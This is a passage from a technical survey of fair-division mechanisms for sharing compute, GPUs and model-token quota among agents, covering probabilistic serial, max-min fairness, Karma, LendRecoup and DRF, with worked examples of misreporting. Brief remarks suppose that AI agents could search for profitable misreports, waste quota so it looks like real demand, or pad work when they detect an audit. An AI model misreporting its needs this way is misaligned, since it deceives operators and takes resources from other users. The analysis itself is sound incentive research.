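Che and Kojima proved that probabilistic serial and random priority converge as the number of copies of each resource type increases without bound. Because random priority is strategyproof, the gains from lying under probabilistic serial must shrink as the two rules approach each other. Their result applies when the number of types stays fixed and the number of agents with each ranking, per copy, approaches a constant. It does not cover the market that Manea studied, where the number of types grows with the number of agents. With any finite number of copies, the two rules are not identical in general. The result extends to types with different numbers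 of copies, to agents that receive several objects, and to groups that the operator treats differently.

It also covers agents that do not know how popular each resource is, but neither rule is then generally ordinally efficient, even in the limit. Che and Kojima prove that, in this case, no rule that treats equals equally can be both strategyproof and ordinally efficient, even with infinitely many agents. Large supply reduces the conflict between honesty and efficiency but cannot remove it when overall demand is uncertain.

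Some rules can reward misreporting even in large markets. *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, by Azevedo and Budish, proposes testing whether honesty becomes approximately optimal as the market grows, for any realistic beliefs an agent might have about the others. Probabilistic serial passes this test, but the Boston mechanism fails because, however many seats there are, an applicant who lists an oversubscribed school first and misses may find that its second choice has already filled up. *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* considers rules under which no small group of agents can change much of what the others get. Among these, all rules that treat equals equally and become both efficient and strategyproof in the limit lead to the same shares in large markets. The choice between random priority and probabilistic serial therefore matters little when supply is plentiful.

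### Claims and supplies of different sizes

Quotas rarely come as equal units with one unit per agent. Schulman and Vazirani extend probabilistic serial to divisible resources in any quantities. Each agent i has a claim $r_i$, the total amount it should receive, and each resource j has a supply $q_j$. Agents draw at rates proportional to their claims and all finish at time 1. An agent with a claim of 60 minutes, for example, draws three times as fast as one with a claim of 20. If total claims exceed total supply, the operator scales them all down by the same factor. As with allowances under random priority, the operator must set the claims in advance.

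For agents with lexicographic preferences, which put their favourite above everything else, they prove that honesty is optimal if the smallest supply is at least as large as the largest claim, that is,

$$\min_j q_j \;\ge\; \max_i r_i.$$

The two agents and three machines from Li and colleagues' example show a case where the condition holds and one where it fails. Agent 1 ranks the machines A, B, C, and agent 2 ranks them B, C, A. Each machine has 60 minutes.

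| Claim of each agent | Agent 1's minutes on A, B, C if honest | Agent 1's minutes on A, B, C if it reports B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60, 0, 0 | 30, 30, 0 |
| 90 minutes | 60, 0, 30 | 60, 30, 0 |

With claims of 60 minutes, agent 1 uses half its claim on B and loses half of A. With claims of 90 minutes, it can take B first and still get all of A, so lying benefits it under any values that fit its true ranking.

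In the proof, B is the best resource that a liar postpones. Every resource that runs out before B under honest reports runs out no later when the agent lies, so the other agents reach B no later than before. Unless the liar would get only its favourite resource by reporting honestly, its claim is too small for it to take all of B, so at least one other agent also draws on B. That agent takes part of whatever the liar leaves, so the liar ends up with less of B and no more of anything it prefers to B, which is always a loss for an agent with lexicographic preferences. The same condition protects against a group of agents lying together if their combined claims fit within the smallest supply.

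How far can claims exceed the smallest supply before lies pay? Schulman and Vazirani report an observation by Jeremy Hurwitz that examples like the one above exist whenever the largest claim is at least

$$\frac{q_1}{1-q_2/\sum_j q_j},$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two smallest supplies. With three machines of 60 minutes, this is 90 minutes. With ten such machines, it is about 67, and with more machines it falls towards 60. Saban and Sethuraman showed that the original condition cannot be relaxed in general. If every claim is one unit and the smallest supply is even slightly less, there are problems for which *no* rule is efficient, free of envy and strategyproof. They also showed that for any given problem of this kind, Schulman and Vazirani's rule has all three properties whenever some rule does.

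The theorem requires agents to draw at steady speeds. Letting an urgent agent draw faster keeps the allocation efficient, but varying the speeds can let an agent gain by lying. In an example from Schulman and Vazirani, four agents share four machines. Agents 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C, D, and agents 3 and 4 rank them B, D, C, A. Agent 1 draws steadily, while the other three draw until time 1/2, pause until 5/6 and then draw at triple speed. If all are honest, A and B run out at time 1/2, and agent 1 gets half of A and half of C. If agent 1 instead reports B as its first choice, it gets a third of B and then joins agent 2 on A. A third of A is left when the others pause, and agent 1 draws all of it. It still gets half of A, with a third of B in place of a third of C.

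The theorem also depends on lexicographic preferences. In the original running example, all claims and supplies are one unit, so the condition holds, but agent 3 still gained by lying because A was worth 90% as much to it as B. In this case, having many copies of each machine helps, as in Kojima and Manea's theorem, but a one-to-one ratio of claim to supply does not.

### Whether lies are hard to find

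Some lies may benefit an agent but be too hard to compute. In *Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015) proved that finding the best lie is NP-hard for an agent with additive values, even if it knows every other agent's report, so no efficient algorithm exists for the general case unless P = NP.

There are two large exceptions, where an agent can find its best misreport efficiently. For an agent with lexicographic preferences, an algorithm builds the best list by adding the agent's resources one at a time, from its favourite down. It keeps the shares of the better ones as large as possible and lists the resources that other agents will reach soonest as early as it can. The algorithm matters only when resources outnumber agents, because otherwise honest reporting is optimal for such an agent. With two agents, the best misreport is easy to find whatever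 values they place on the resources, because the rule gives the same result as cutting every resource in half and letting the agents pick halves in turn, and researchers solved that problem in 1971.

Hardness also does little to prevent manipulation in small problems. With ten machines there are about 3.6 million possible rankings, and one run of probabilistic serial for ten agents takes a few hundred simple operations, so an agent can try them all in seconds. With twenty machines there are too many rankings to try, but an agent does not need the best lie. It could try only the 19 swaps of neighbouring machines in its ranking and take the best of those. An AI agent that can run code could do either search, so the laboratory evidence Wang and colleagues mention, that people do not manipulate probabilistic serial optimally, is a weak guide to how such agents would behave.

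Keeping agents' rankings private protects against misreporting better than relying on the difficulty of computing a beneficial lie, because all these searches need the other agents' rankings. Aziz and colleagues note that an agent without those rankings gets the best guaranteed result by reporting honestly, since its worst case is that all the others share its ranking. An operator can therefore make lying riskier by keeping rankings private. It should also hide how quickly each resource runs out, since an agent that sees this over many rounds can work out which resources to take early.

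### When every agent lies

The incentive ratio measures how much one agent can gain by misreporting. For the case where all agents report strategically, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015) proved in *Equilibria Under the Probabilistic Serial Rule* that there is always a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports in which no agent gains by changing its own. Their proof divides time into tiny steps in which the agents take turns drawing, which makes the procedure a finite game that can be solved backwards from the last step. Finding an equilibrium is NP-hard in general.

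Agents that respond to one another may never reach an equilibrium. In an example from the same work, two agents share five machines, and each agent values its first choice at 4, its second at 3, and so on down to 0 for its last. The agents take turns switching to their best report given the other's current report.

| Reports | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 6 | 7 |
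| After agent 1 switches | 7.5 | 6 |
| After agent 2 switches | 6 | 7 |
| After agent 1 switches again | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| After agent 2 switches again | 7 | 6.5 |

Agent 1's next switch returns the reports to those in the second row, so the last four rows repeat forever. Over a full cycle, agent 1 averages 7 and agent 2 averages 6, compared with 6 and 7 when both report honestly. The average total is unchanged, but agent 2 loses one unit of value to agent 1.

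For two agents, there is always an equilibrium that gives the same allocation as honest reporting, and an algorithm finds it quickly. For larger groups, Aziz and colleagues searched for equilibria by computer. They generated 300 problems with random values for each size and each of six ways of producing rankings, one of which used real students' course choices. Four agents and four objects allow 331,776 combinations of reports, and checking them all took about 15 minutes per problem.

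The vast majority of equilibria had the same total value as honest reporting. Slightly more of the others raised the total than lowered it, with the largest rise under 23% and the largest fall under 18%. These results are reassuring about total value, but the groups had at most four agents, and the search counted equilibria without showing which ones real agents would reach. An equilibrium with the same total value can also leave envy or waste, as Ekici and Kesten found. Agents that keep adjusting to one another, as in the cycle above, may not reach an equilibrium at all.

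### Token pools and whole machines

Suppose a company has separate quotas for three families of models, each of 2,000,000 tokens per minute, and each agent may draw up to 100,000 in total. Each pool then holds 20 claims. This easily satisfies Schulman and Vazirani's condition, so honesty is optimal for an agent with lexicographic preferences. For other agents, each pool counts as 20 copies in Kojima and Manea's bound, so honesty is optimal if consecutive choices in the agent's ranking differ by at least 9% of the value of its top choice. If the allowance is 20,000 tokens instead, each pool holds 100 claims and the required gap falls to under 2%. An agent whose options are closer in value than that has little reason to look for a profitable misreport.

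This calculation assumes that a token's value to an agent doesn't depend on how many the agent already has. It also assumes that identical resources are pooled as one type. If an operator lists 20 identical GPUs separately, agents have to rank GPUs they value equally and can choose the order strategically.

Three different machines and two agents that each want 90 minutes are the opposite case. A lie can raise an agent's value by half, can be found in six tries, and helps under any values that fit the ranking. Cutting the allowance to 60 minutes removes agent 1's gain from lying, but it leaves 60 of the 180 minutes idle. The operator might want to hand these out in a second round, but then the lie helps again. If agent 1 ranks B first, it gets half of B and half of A in the first round, and agent 2 gets half of B and half of C. The other half of A remains for the second round, and agent 2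 prefers the remaining half of C, so agent 1 again ends up with all of A and half of B.

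## One shared quota and overstated demand

Agents that call the same model share one pool, and the only thing they report is how much they need, so they are tempted to overstate it. Suppose three agents share 100 units of API quota per minute. Agent 1 needs 20 units, agent 2 needs 40 and agent 3 needs 80, and none can use more.

Under probabilistic serial, all three agents draw on the pool at the same speed, and each stops when it has the amount it asked for. Agent 1 stops at 20 units. Agents 2 and 3 continue until they have 40 each, which empties the pool. With one resource and a stopping point for each agent, probabilistic serial is the same rule as max-min fairness. Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Proportional Sharing*, call max-min one of the most widely used policies in computing systems and mention schedulers for Hadoop and Spark, which process large datasets on many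 machines.

The rule amounts to a common cap. If agent i asks for $d_i$ and the supply is S, the agent receives

$$\min(d_i,\lambda),\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_i \min(d_i,\lambda)=S.$$

The cap λ is 40 in the example. If the requests add up to less than the supply, there is no cap and every agent gets what it asked for.

### Why overstating gains nothing

Agent 3 wants more than 40 units, but it gets 40 whether it claims 80 or 1,000, because it is still drawing when the pool runs out. A claim below 40 would only make it stop sooner. Agents 1 and 2 already have all they need.

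Exaggerating does not hurt the agent either. If agent 1 claims 80, each agent gets 33.3 units. Agent 1 uses 20 and leaves 13.3 idle, while agents 2 and 3 lose 6.7 each. An agent that is unsure how many tokens its task will take therefore has good reason to claim the top of its estimated range. Strategyproofness means that an agent cannot gain by making a false claim, but it does not guarantee that claims are accurate.

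An operator can avoid some of this waste by letting agents draw from the pool as they work, without asking for claims in advance. When the pool runs short, it slows them all to the same rate. Agent 1 then stops at 20 because its work is done, and no unused quota stays reserved for it.

### Sprumont's theorem

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, studied agents who divide a fixed amount of one good. Each agent has a best amount and likes an allocation less the further it lies from that amount in either direction. Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only one that is efficient, strategyproof and anonymous. Efficiency means that no agent gets more than its best amount in a shortage, or less in a surplus. Anonymity means that if agents swap reports, they swap shares. The theorem also holds with envy-freeness in place of anonymity. According to Bergantiños,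 Massó and Neme (2013), in *The Division Problem under Constraints*, Ching showed in 1994 that anonymity can be weakened to equal treatment of equals.

The uniform rule is the same as max-min fairness when agents want more in total than is available. If they want less, the rule gives some agents more than they want, because Sprumont's model requires the group to divide the whole amount, as with a fixed load of work. Quota can go unused, so only the shortage case matters here.

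No other rule works, for the following reason. Suppose the other agents' claims are fixed and one agent's claim varies. If some claim leaves the agent short, no other claim can give it more, because an agent that needed the amount in the first claim would switch to the other. All claims that leave it short therefore give it the same amount. This amount acts as a cap, and the rule must meet any claim below it in full. The same argument holds when extra units are worthless to agents but not harmful.

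Suppose all three agents claim 100 units. Equal treatment gives each 33.3, so agent 1's cap is 33.3 when the others claim 100. If agent 1 claims 20, it gets 20, and the other two, whose claims are still identical, get 40 each. Agent 2's cap is therefore 40, and if it claims 40, it gets 40. That leaves 40 for agent 3, so its cap is 40, and it gets 40 if it claims 80. The shares are 20, 40 and 40, as under max-min fairness.

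Many tasks need a minimum amount to be worth starting. Bergantiños and colleagues extend the rule to agents that must receive either nothing or an amount between a known minimum and maximum. Suppose agent 3 needs at least 60 units to finish anything. The extended rule gives it 60 and divides the other 40 equally between agents 1 and 2. This works only if the operator can check the minimum. If agent 2 could falsely claim a minimum of 40, it would get 40 units, agent 3 would get 60 and agent 1 would get none. Bergantiños and colleagues assume objective, verifiable limits. They report from their earlier work that strategyproofness is too demanding when the acceptable amounts are private.

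### Random priority as a draw and as an average

Under random priority, each agent in turn takes what it needs from the remaining quota. The table shows the result for each order, first with honest claims and then with agent 1 claiming 80 units instead of 20. The example is not from the literature.

| Order drawn | Units for agents 1, 2, 3 if agent 1 claims 20 | Units for agents 1, 2, 3 if agent 1 claims 80 |
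|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 20, 40, 40 | 80, 20, 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 20, 0, 80 | 80, 0, 20 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20, 40, 40 | 60, 40, 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 40, 60 | 0, 40, 60 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 20, 0, 80 | 20, 0, 80 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0, 20, 80 | 0, 20, 80 |
| Average | 13.3, 23.3, 63.3 | 40, 20, 40 |

If the operator draws one order and carries it out, agent 1 gains nothing from the false claim. It gets the 20 units it needs in the same four orders whether or not it lies, and the extra units it gets in three of them are useless to it. The draw gives agents no reason to overstate demand, but its results are uneven, since agents 1 and 2 each get nothing a third of the time. Agent 3 gets its full 80 units in half of the orders. If its task is worthless with less, it does better under this lottery than under max-min fairness, which always gives it 40.

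Suppose the operator avoids the unevenness by giving each agent its average as a fixed quota. If agent 1 reports its need honestly, it gets 13.3 units, two thirds of what it needs. If it claims 80, it gets 40, which covers its need and leaves 20 units idle. Agent 2's quota then falls from 23.3 to 20 and agent 3's from 63.3 to 40.

Averaging gives agents a reason to overstate demand because surplus from the lucky orders can make up for the shortfall in the unlucky ones. When a single order is drawn instead, the 80 units an agent would get in one order cannot help it in another where it gets none. As with the job that needed 40 minutes on one machine, averaging preserves honest reporting under random priority only if value is linear in the amount, over the whole range the agent might receive. An agent with linear value always wants more, so its honest claim is already as large as possible.

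An operator could hold a new draw every minute, but unused quota would then have to expire. If agent 1 could save what it did not use, it would claim 80 every minute, receive 40 on average and use 20, as with the fixed quotas.

### When spare units are worth something

The case for max-min fairness depends on the assumption that units beyond an agent's need are worthless to it. This may be the least safe assumption for language-model agents, which can spend spare tokens on a second attempt or on checking their work. Freeman and colleagues model an agent that places a high value on each unit up to its demand and a low value on each unit beyond it. Suppose two agents each contribute one unit to a pool, and agent 1 needs two units while agent 2 needs none. Max-min fairness gives both units to agent 1. If agent 2 claims to need one, it gets one and gains a little from it.

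No other rule solves this problem. Suppose neither of the two agents needs any units, but both would make some use of spare ones. An efficient rule hands out both units, so at least one agent gets fewer than two. If that agent claims to need two, efficiency requires the rule to give it both, so it gains by lying. Freeman and colleagues conclude that no rule can be both strategyproof and efficient once spare units have value. The operator therefore has to accept some false claims or some waste.

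### Demand that changes over time

In *Karma*, Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) analysed usage records from Google and from Snowflake, a cloud database company. For 40% to 70% of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average. An operator that divides the resource once, based on initial demands, therefore leaves much of it idle and also gives users a reason to overstate those demands. In one of their examples, a user that overstates its first request gets five useful units over five periods instead of three.

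Applying max-min fairness afresh in each period avoids both problems, but the totals can become very uneven. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, give an example with three agents that need the same total over three periods. Scaled up to a pool of 120 units per minute, in which each agent's fixed share would be 40, it looks like this:

| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
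| Agents 1 and 2 each need | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| Agent 3 needs | 0 | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Agents 1 and 2 each get | 60 | 60 | 40 | 160 |
| Agent 3 gets | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Agent 3 gave up its share for two minutes and got nothing in return. Among n agents with the same average demand, one can get on the order of n times as much as another. Even so, under max-min fairness in each period, no agent can gain by misreporting its demand if units beyond that demand are worthless to it, and no agent does worse than it would with its own 40 units a minute. Whether the uneven totals are unfair depends on whether unused quota should count as a loan to the other agents.

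One fix is to equalise running totals by giving scarce units first to the agent that has received least so far, a rule Freeman and colleagues call dynamic max-min. In the example, agent 3 gets the whole pool in minute 3, and every agent ends with 120. But the rule can leave an agent worse off than its fixed share would, because an agent that has used little can still lose out to one that has used even less. It also rewards understating demand. The next table scales another example from Freeman and colleagues to the same pool of 120.

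| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs in minutes 1, 2, 3 | 120, 120, 120 | 120, 0, 120 | 0, 120, 0 |
| Gets if all are honest | 60, 30, 45 | 60, 0, 75 | 0, 90, 0 |
| Gets if agent 1 claims 0 in minute 1 | 0, 60, 90 | 120, 0, 30 | 0, 60, 0 |

Agent 1 raises its total from 135 to 150 by sitting out the first minute. It enters minute 2 having received as much as agent 3 instead of 60 units more, and it enters minute 3 having received less than agent 2. Agent 2's total also rises to 150, and agent 3's falls from 90 to 60. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) reports the same weakness when agents need several resources at once.

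### Karma

Vuppalapati and colleagues' scheme, Karma, keeps the history in the form of credits. Every user has a fair share of the resource, and the operator guarantees it a fraction α of that share in each period. The rest of the pool is open for borrowing. Each period works as follows:

1. Every user receives free credits equal to the part of its fair share that is not guaranteed.
2. A user that needs less than its guaranteed amount donates the difference, and it earns one credit for each donated unit that someone borrows.
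3. A user that needs more than its guaranteed amount borrows, and it pays one credit per unit. If there is too little to go round, the users with the most credits borrow first.

In the paper's example, three users share six units. Each has a fair share of two units, a guarantee of one, and six credits to start. User C needs little in the first three periods and has 11 credits by the fourth, while A has 6 and B has 7. When demand then exceeds supply, C gets four units and the others get one each. After five periods, each user has received eight units. Applying max-min fairness in each period would have given A ten and C five.

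Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma on Amazon's cloud with 100 users sharing a memory cache for 900 one-second periods, using Snowflake's recorded demands and an α of 0.5. Relative to demand, the best-off user received about 1.5 times as much as the worst-off user, compared with 4 times under max-min fairness. Both rules kept about 95% of the memory in use. Users that hoarded by always claiming at least their fair share would have had 1.17 to 1.6 times as much of their demand met if they had reported it honestly. Because these users followed fixed scripts, the test measured the loss from hoarding but not whether a strategic user would find a more effective way to misreport its demand.

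Such a lie exists, and it involves understating demand. Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that claiming too much never raises a user's useful total, because borrowed units cost credits whether the user needs them or not. Claiming too little can raise it by a factor of at most 1.5. In their proof, the combined gain of all users who benefit cannot exceed the useful total the liar would get by reporting honestly, and some other user gains at least as much as the liar, as agent 2 did above. The liar's gain is therefore at most half its honest total.

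The gain depends on knowing everyone's future demand. If a user guesses wrong, its total can fall by a factor of (n + 2)/2, which is six with ten users. This risk strongly deters strangers, but agents that run on a published schedule may be able to predict one another's demand fairly well. A group that lies together can gain up to a factor of 2. A newcomer starts with the average number of credits, so an agent in debt might gain by leaving and returning under a new identity.

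These proofs cover only the version with no guaranteed share (α = 0), which is the same as dynamic max-min, as Zahedi and Freeman point out. The experiment used a different version, for which the bounds are unproven.

### Fixed budgets and repaid loans

Freeman and colleagues' answer is a fixed budget. Under their *flexible lending* rule, each agent starts with tokens equal to its fixed share over all the periods. It pays one token for every unit it receives and drops out when its tokens are gone. With a pool of 120 units and four minutes, each of three agents starts with 160 tokens. In this scaled version of their example, all the claims are honest:

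| | Needs in minutes 1 to 4 | Gets in minutes 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 120, 40, 40, 0 | 120, 40, 0, 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0, 80, 40, 80 | 0, 80, 60, 20 |
| Agent 3 | 0, 0, 0, 160 | 0, 0, 60, 100 |

Every agent gets exactly 160 units in total, so an agent that lies about its demand can only move units from one minute to another. Freeman and colleagues prove that it gives up units it needed and gets back units that may be worth less to it. The rule is therefore strategyproof, even if spare units have some value.

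The table also shows a drawback. In minute 3, agent 1 still needs 40 units but has no tokens left. Agent 3 has to take 60 units it does not need and spend tokens on them, which leaves it short in minute 4. In the worst case, an agent gets half of the useful units that its fixed share would have given it. In simulations the loss was at most 2%. The operator must also fix the number of periods in advance, which is awkward for a service that runs indefinitely.

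Zahedi and Freeman try to preserve efficiency instead. They call a rule *credit fair* if agents that lend units gain credits, agents that borrow lose them, and lenders have priority when they want their units back. Their rule, LendRecoup, adds an agent's credit balance to its fixed share and meets demands up to that limit before it gives anyone more. In the three-minute example, agent 3 has lent 80 units by minute 3, so its limit is 40 + 80 = 120. Agents 1 and 2 owe 40 each, so their limits are zero. Agent 3 gets the whole pool, and each agent ends with a total of 120 units over the three minutes.

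Zahedi and Freeman also prove that no anonymous rule can be efficient, credit fair and strategyproof. In their counterexample, an agent again gains by understating its demand. It needs its own share in the first period but claims to need nothing, earns credit for the loan, and raises its total over five periods from 4 units to 4.5. LendRecoup removes the incentive to lie only for an agent that ignores the future, since no lie helps it in the current period.

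The simulations compared four rules using Google's records from a 2011 computing cluster, with 50 agents and 500 periods in each run. The second column gives the worst-off agent's total as a fraction of the best-off agent's, after adjusting both totals for the size of the agents' shares.

| Rule | Agents worse off than with a fixed share | Worst-off relative to best-off |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min in each period | 0% | 0.08 |
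| Dynamic max-min | 35.8% | 0.40 |
| Karma | 36.5% | 0.39 |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 0.26 |

The losses were small, since the worst-off agent under Karma or dynamic max-min still got about 96% of what its fixed share would have given it. Evenness also depends on how it is measured, and max-min in each period was the most even of the four rules relative to what each agent would have had alone. Total useful allocation was the same under all four, so the choice of rule affects only who gets it and when. The simulated agents were all honest, so the results don't show how much manipulation each rule would suffer.

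### Urgency, and rules that learn from reports

Credits record how much an agent has had, but not which request matters most. *Quota Marketplace* (2026), on quota for training machine-learning models, argues that giving priority to whoever has had least treats all requests as equally valuable. One remedy is to let agents bid credits. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), users gain points when they yield and lose them when they take the resource, so they can save points for urgent moments. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) studies this kind of bidding in an experiment with people. In its example, a car that bids 6 credits goes ahead of one that bids 3, and part of the payment goes to the car that waited. The total number of credits stays constant, so the system can run indefinitely. However, agents have to decide how much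 to bid, which is harder than stating a need.

Agents can also manipulate rules that adjust to past reports. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, study a planner that gives one item per round to one of several agents while staying within long-term budgets. The standard method gives each budget an internal price and updates it after every round. In their simulations, agents that learned by trial and error came to misreport their values to move these prices, and total value fell. Their solution holds prices fixed for long blocks of rounds, occasionally allocates at random, and charges the winner. Reports are then nearly truthful, and the loss in total value grows only about as fast as is unavoidable even with honest agents. Max-min fairness in each period is immune to this kind of manipulation because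 it doesn't use past reports.

The charge is a real payment, which agents sharing a company's quota may be unable to make. Dai and colleagues review recent work without payments, including papers from 2025 and 2026, and find that it usually needs a stronger assumption, namely that the planner knows how the agents' values are distributed, fixes each agent's fair share in advance, or can verify some reports. In the work they consider closest to their own, by Yin and colleagues (2022), all agents have the same distribution of values, so the planner can spot a liar by comparing its reports with everyone else's. This might also work for a fleet of agents that do similar jobs, provided that they do not all exaggerate together.

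### What metering can check

API providers already count tokens, so an operator can compare what an agent claimed with what it used. But an agent's recorded use may differ from its need. Suppose agent 1 needs 20 units and agent 3 needs 80, as in the first example, and the operator checks the record afterwards.

| What happened | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 claimed 80, got 33 and used 20 | The claim was too high, through a lie or an honest overestimate |
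| Agent 1 claimed 80, got 33 and spent 13 on pointless work | Agent 1 appears to need at least 33 |
| Agent 3 claimed 80, got 40 and used 40 | Agent 3 used everything it got, which fits a need of 40 or of 400 |
| An agent that needed 40 claimed 0 and got 0 | The claim matches the use exactly |

Metering identifies only the careless exaggerator in the first row. If the operator penalises unused quota, the agent has a reason to waste it, which costs money and looks like real demand. Usage records also don't show how much an agent needed beyond its grant. The operator can learn more by occasionally granting a claim in full and measuring what the agent uses, although an agent that can tell when this is happening could pad its work.

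The last row matters most for credit schemes. Under Karma and LendRecoup, an agent can gain by claiming less than it needs, and an agent that claims nothing and receives nothing has the same record as an idle agent. To tell them apart, the operator would need evidence from outside the meter, such as a task queue the agent does not control.

Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, consider a provider that must accept or reject each task on arrival, before it can verify the task's value, duration or resource needs. Understating a task's needs doesn't help the agent, because the provider cuts the task off before it finishes. To deter other lies, the provider charges the agent the lowest value it could have reported and still had the task accepted. Without payments, an operator can deduct credits for units granted instead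 of units used, as Karma does. Overstating demand then lowers the agent's later priority, and the operator does not have to judge whether the work was necessary.

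## Resources that are needed together or can replace one another

Under both random priority and probabilistic serial, agents rank resources one by one. That is awkward for an agent whose job needs processors, memory and model calls at the same time, because each is useless without the others. It is also awkward for an agent that can work equally well with either of two tools, because it has no preference between them to report.

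### Resources in fixed proportions

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) presents DRF, a rule designed for jobs that need several resources in fixed proportions. In its example, two agents share a system with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of agent 2's needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. A task of agent 1 takes 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so agent 1's *dominant resource*, the one it uses the largest fraction of, is memory. A task of agent 2 takes 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so agent 2's dominant resource is CPU.

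The scheduler repeatedly gives a task to the agent with the smallest dominant share, which is the fraction it holds of its dominant resource.

| Next task goes to | Agent 1's dominant share | Agent 2's dominant share | CPUs left | GB left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Agent 1 | 2/9 | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Agent 2 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 13 |
| Agent 1 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1 | 8 |
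| Agent 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4 |

Agent 1 ends with three tasks and agent 2 with two. If each agent had received half of the system, they could have run 2.25 and 1.5 tasks. Kube-Batch's design note *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* describes the same procedure for a cluster scheduler and includes GPUs among the resources.

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, reduce the calculation to one line. Divide each agent's needs by its dominant need, so that the dominant resource counts as 1. Agent 1's needs become 1/2 for CPUs and 1 for memory, and agent 2's become 1 and 1/6. If $d_{ir}$ is agent i's adjusted need for resource r, every agent's dominant share is

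$$x=\frac{1}{\max_r\sum_i d_{ir}}.$$

The needs add up to 3/2 for CPUs and 7/6 for memory, so x is 2/3.

Model quota can be treated as a third resource. Suppose the agents also share 120,000 tokens per minute, and each task uses 30,000 for agent 1 and 20,000 for agent 2. Running three tasks for agent 1 and two for agent 2 would need 130,000. Tokens are now agent 1's dominant resource, and the formula again gives x = 2/3. Agent 2 still runs two tasks, but agent 1 runs two and two thirds instead of three.

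DRF has four guarantees, and most of the reasoning is short if every agent needs at least a little of every resource:

- **Efficiency.** Some resource runs out, and everyone needs it, so no agent can run more tasks unless another runs fewer.
- **At least an equal split.** No adjusted need exceeds 1, so with n agents the sum in the formula is at most n, and every agent's dominant share is at least 1/n.
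- **No envy.** An agent holds a fraction x of its dominant resource, and nobody else holds more than x of anything.
- **Strategyproofness.** Suppose an agent misstates its proportions. If x does not rise, the agent gets no more of its true dominant resource than before. If x rises, all the other agents take more of the resource that used to run out, which leaves no more of it for the agent than it had. Either way, the agent cannot run more tasks.

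If some agents do not need the resource that runs out, they keep receiving the others in further rounds. Parkes and colleagues proved that the guarantees still hold in this case, and also when agents have different weights, with the fairness properties adjusted to match. Even a group of agents cannot gain by lying together.

With a single quota, an agent lost nothing by asking for too much, but under DRF, padding one part of a request can reduce the number of tasks the agent can complete. If agent 1 claims 2 CPUs per task instead of 1, it gets 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB, which is enough for only 2.25 tasks. Agent 2 falls from 2 tasks to 1.5. Doubling the whole request has no effect, because only the proportions matter.

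Dominant resource fairness (DRF) is close to probabilistic serial with one bundle per agent. All agents draw resources at once, each in its own proportions, at speeds that keep their dominant shares equal. When a resource an agent needs runs out, the agent stops drawing, because the remaining resources are useless to it without that one, whereas under probabilistic serial it would move on to its next choice. When there is only one resource, both rules become max-min fairness.

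The guarantees can reduce total output. Suppose one agent needs only CPUs, another needs only memory, and 98 others need both in equal fractions. DRF gives each agent a dominant share of 1/99, so the shares total 1.01. Giving all the CPUs to the first agent and all the memory to the second would bring the total to 2. Parkes and colleagues showed that with m resources DRF can fall to roughly 1/m of the best total, and that the same is true of any rule that satisfies even one of the equal-split guarantee, envy-freeness or strategyproofness.

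DRF also assumes that half a task is worth half as much as a whole one. Parkes and colleagues studied agents that get no value from part of a task. Efficiency can then rule out envy-freeness, because when two identical agents compete for resources that fit only one task, one must get them and the other will envy it. The paper therefore allows an agent to envy another by at most one task's worth of resources. No rule for whole tasks can be efficient and strategyproof while also meeting either this weaker requirement or the equal-split guarantee. The paper's rule gives up strategyproofness but is efficient and meets both of the other requirements. It assigns one task at a time, each time choosing the task that keeps the largest share held by any agent as low as possible.

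### Agents with several acceptable bundles

Many jobs can use a second-choice set of resources. An agent might prefer a sandbox (an isolated machine for running code) together with quota for a large model, but accept quota for a smaller model if it can't have both. Schulman and Vazirani let agents rank bundles as well as single resources. Each agent draws resources in the proportions its favourite available bundle requires, and moves to its next choice when any part of that bundle runs out. The allocation is still efficient for agents with lexicographic preferences, and it is envy-free when all agents have equal claims.

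But an agent can again gain by lying about its preferences. In the counterexample, four agents each claim one unit from a supply of one unit of A, one of B and two of C. Agent 1 prefers A, then B, then C. Agents 2 and 3 want A and B together in equal parts, and otherwise C. Agent 4 prefers B, then C, then A.

| | Everyone is honest | Agent 1 lists B first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 of A, 1/2 of C | 2/3 of A, 1/3 of B |
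| Agents 2 and 3, each | 1/4 of A, 1/4 of B, 1/2 of C | 1/6 of A, 1/6 of B, 2/3 of C |
| Agent 4 | 1/2 of B, 1/2 of C | 1/3 of B, 2/3 of C |

If everyone is honest, A and B both run out at time 1/2. If agent 1 starts on B instead, B runs out at time 1/3. Agents 2 and 3 then have no more use for A, so agent 1 gets the remaining two thirds. The lie gets agent 1 more of its first choice and more of its top two combined, so agent 1 benefits under any values that fit its ranking. This happens even though no claim exceeds the supply of any resource, the condition that makes honesty optimal for lexicographic agents when everyone ranks single resources.

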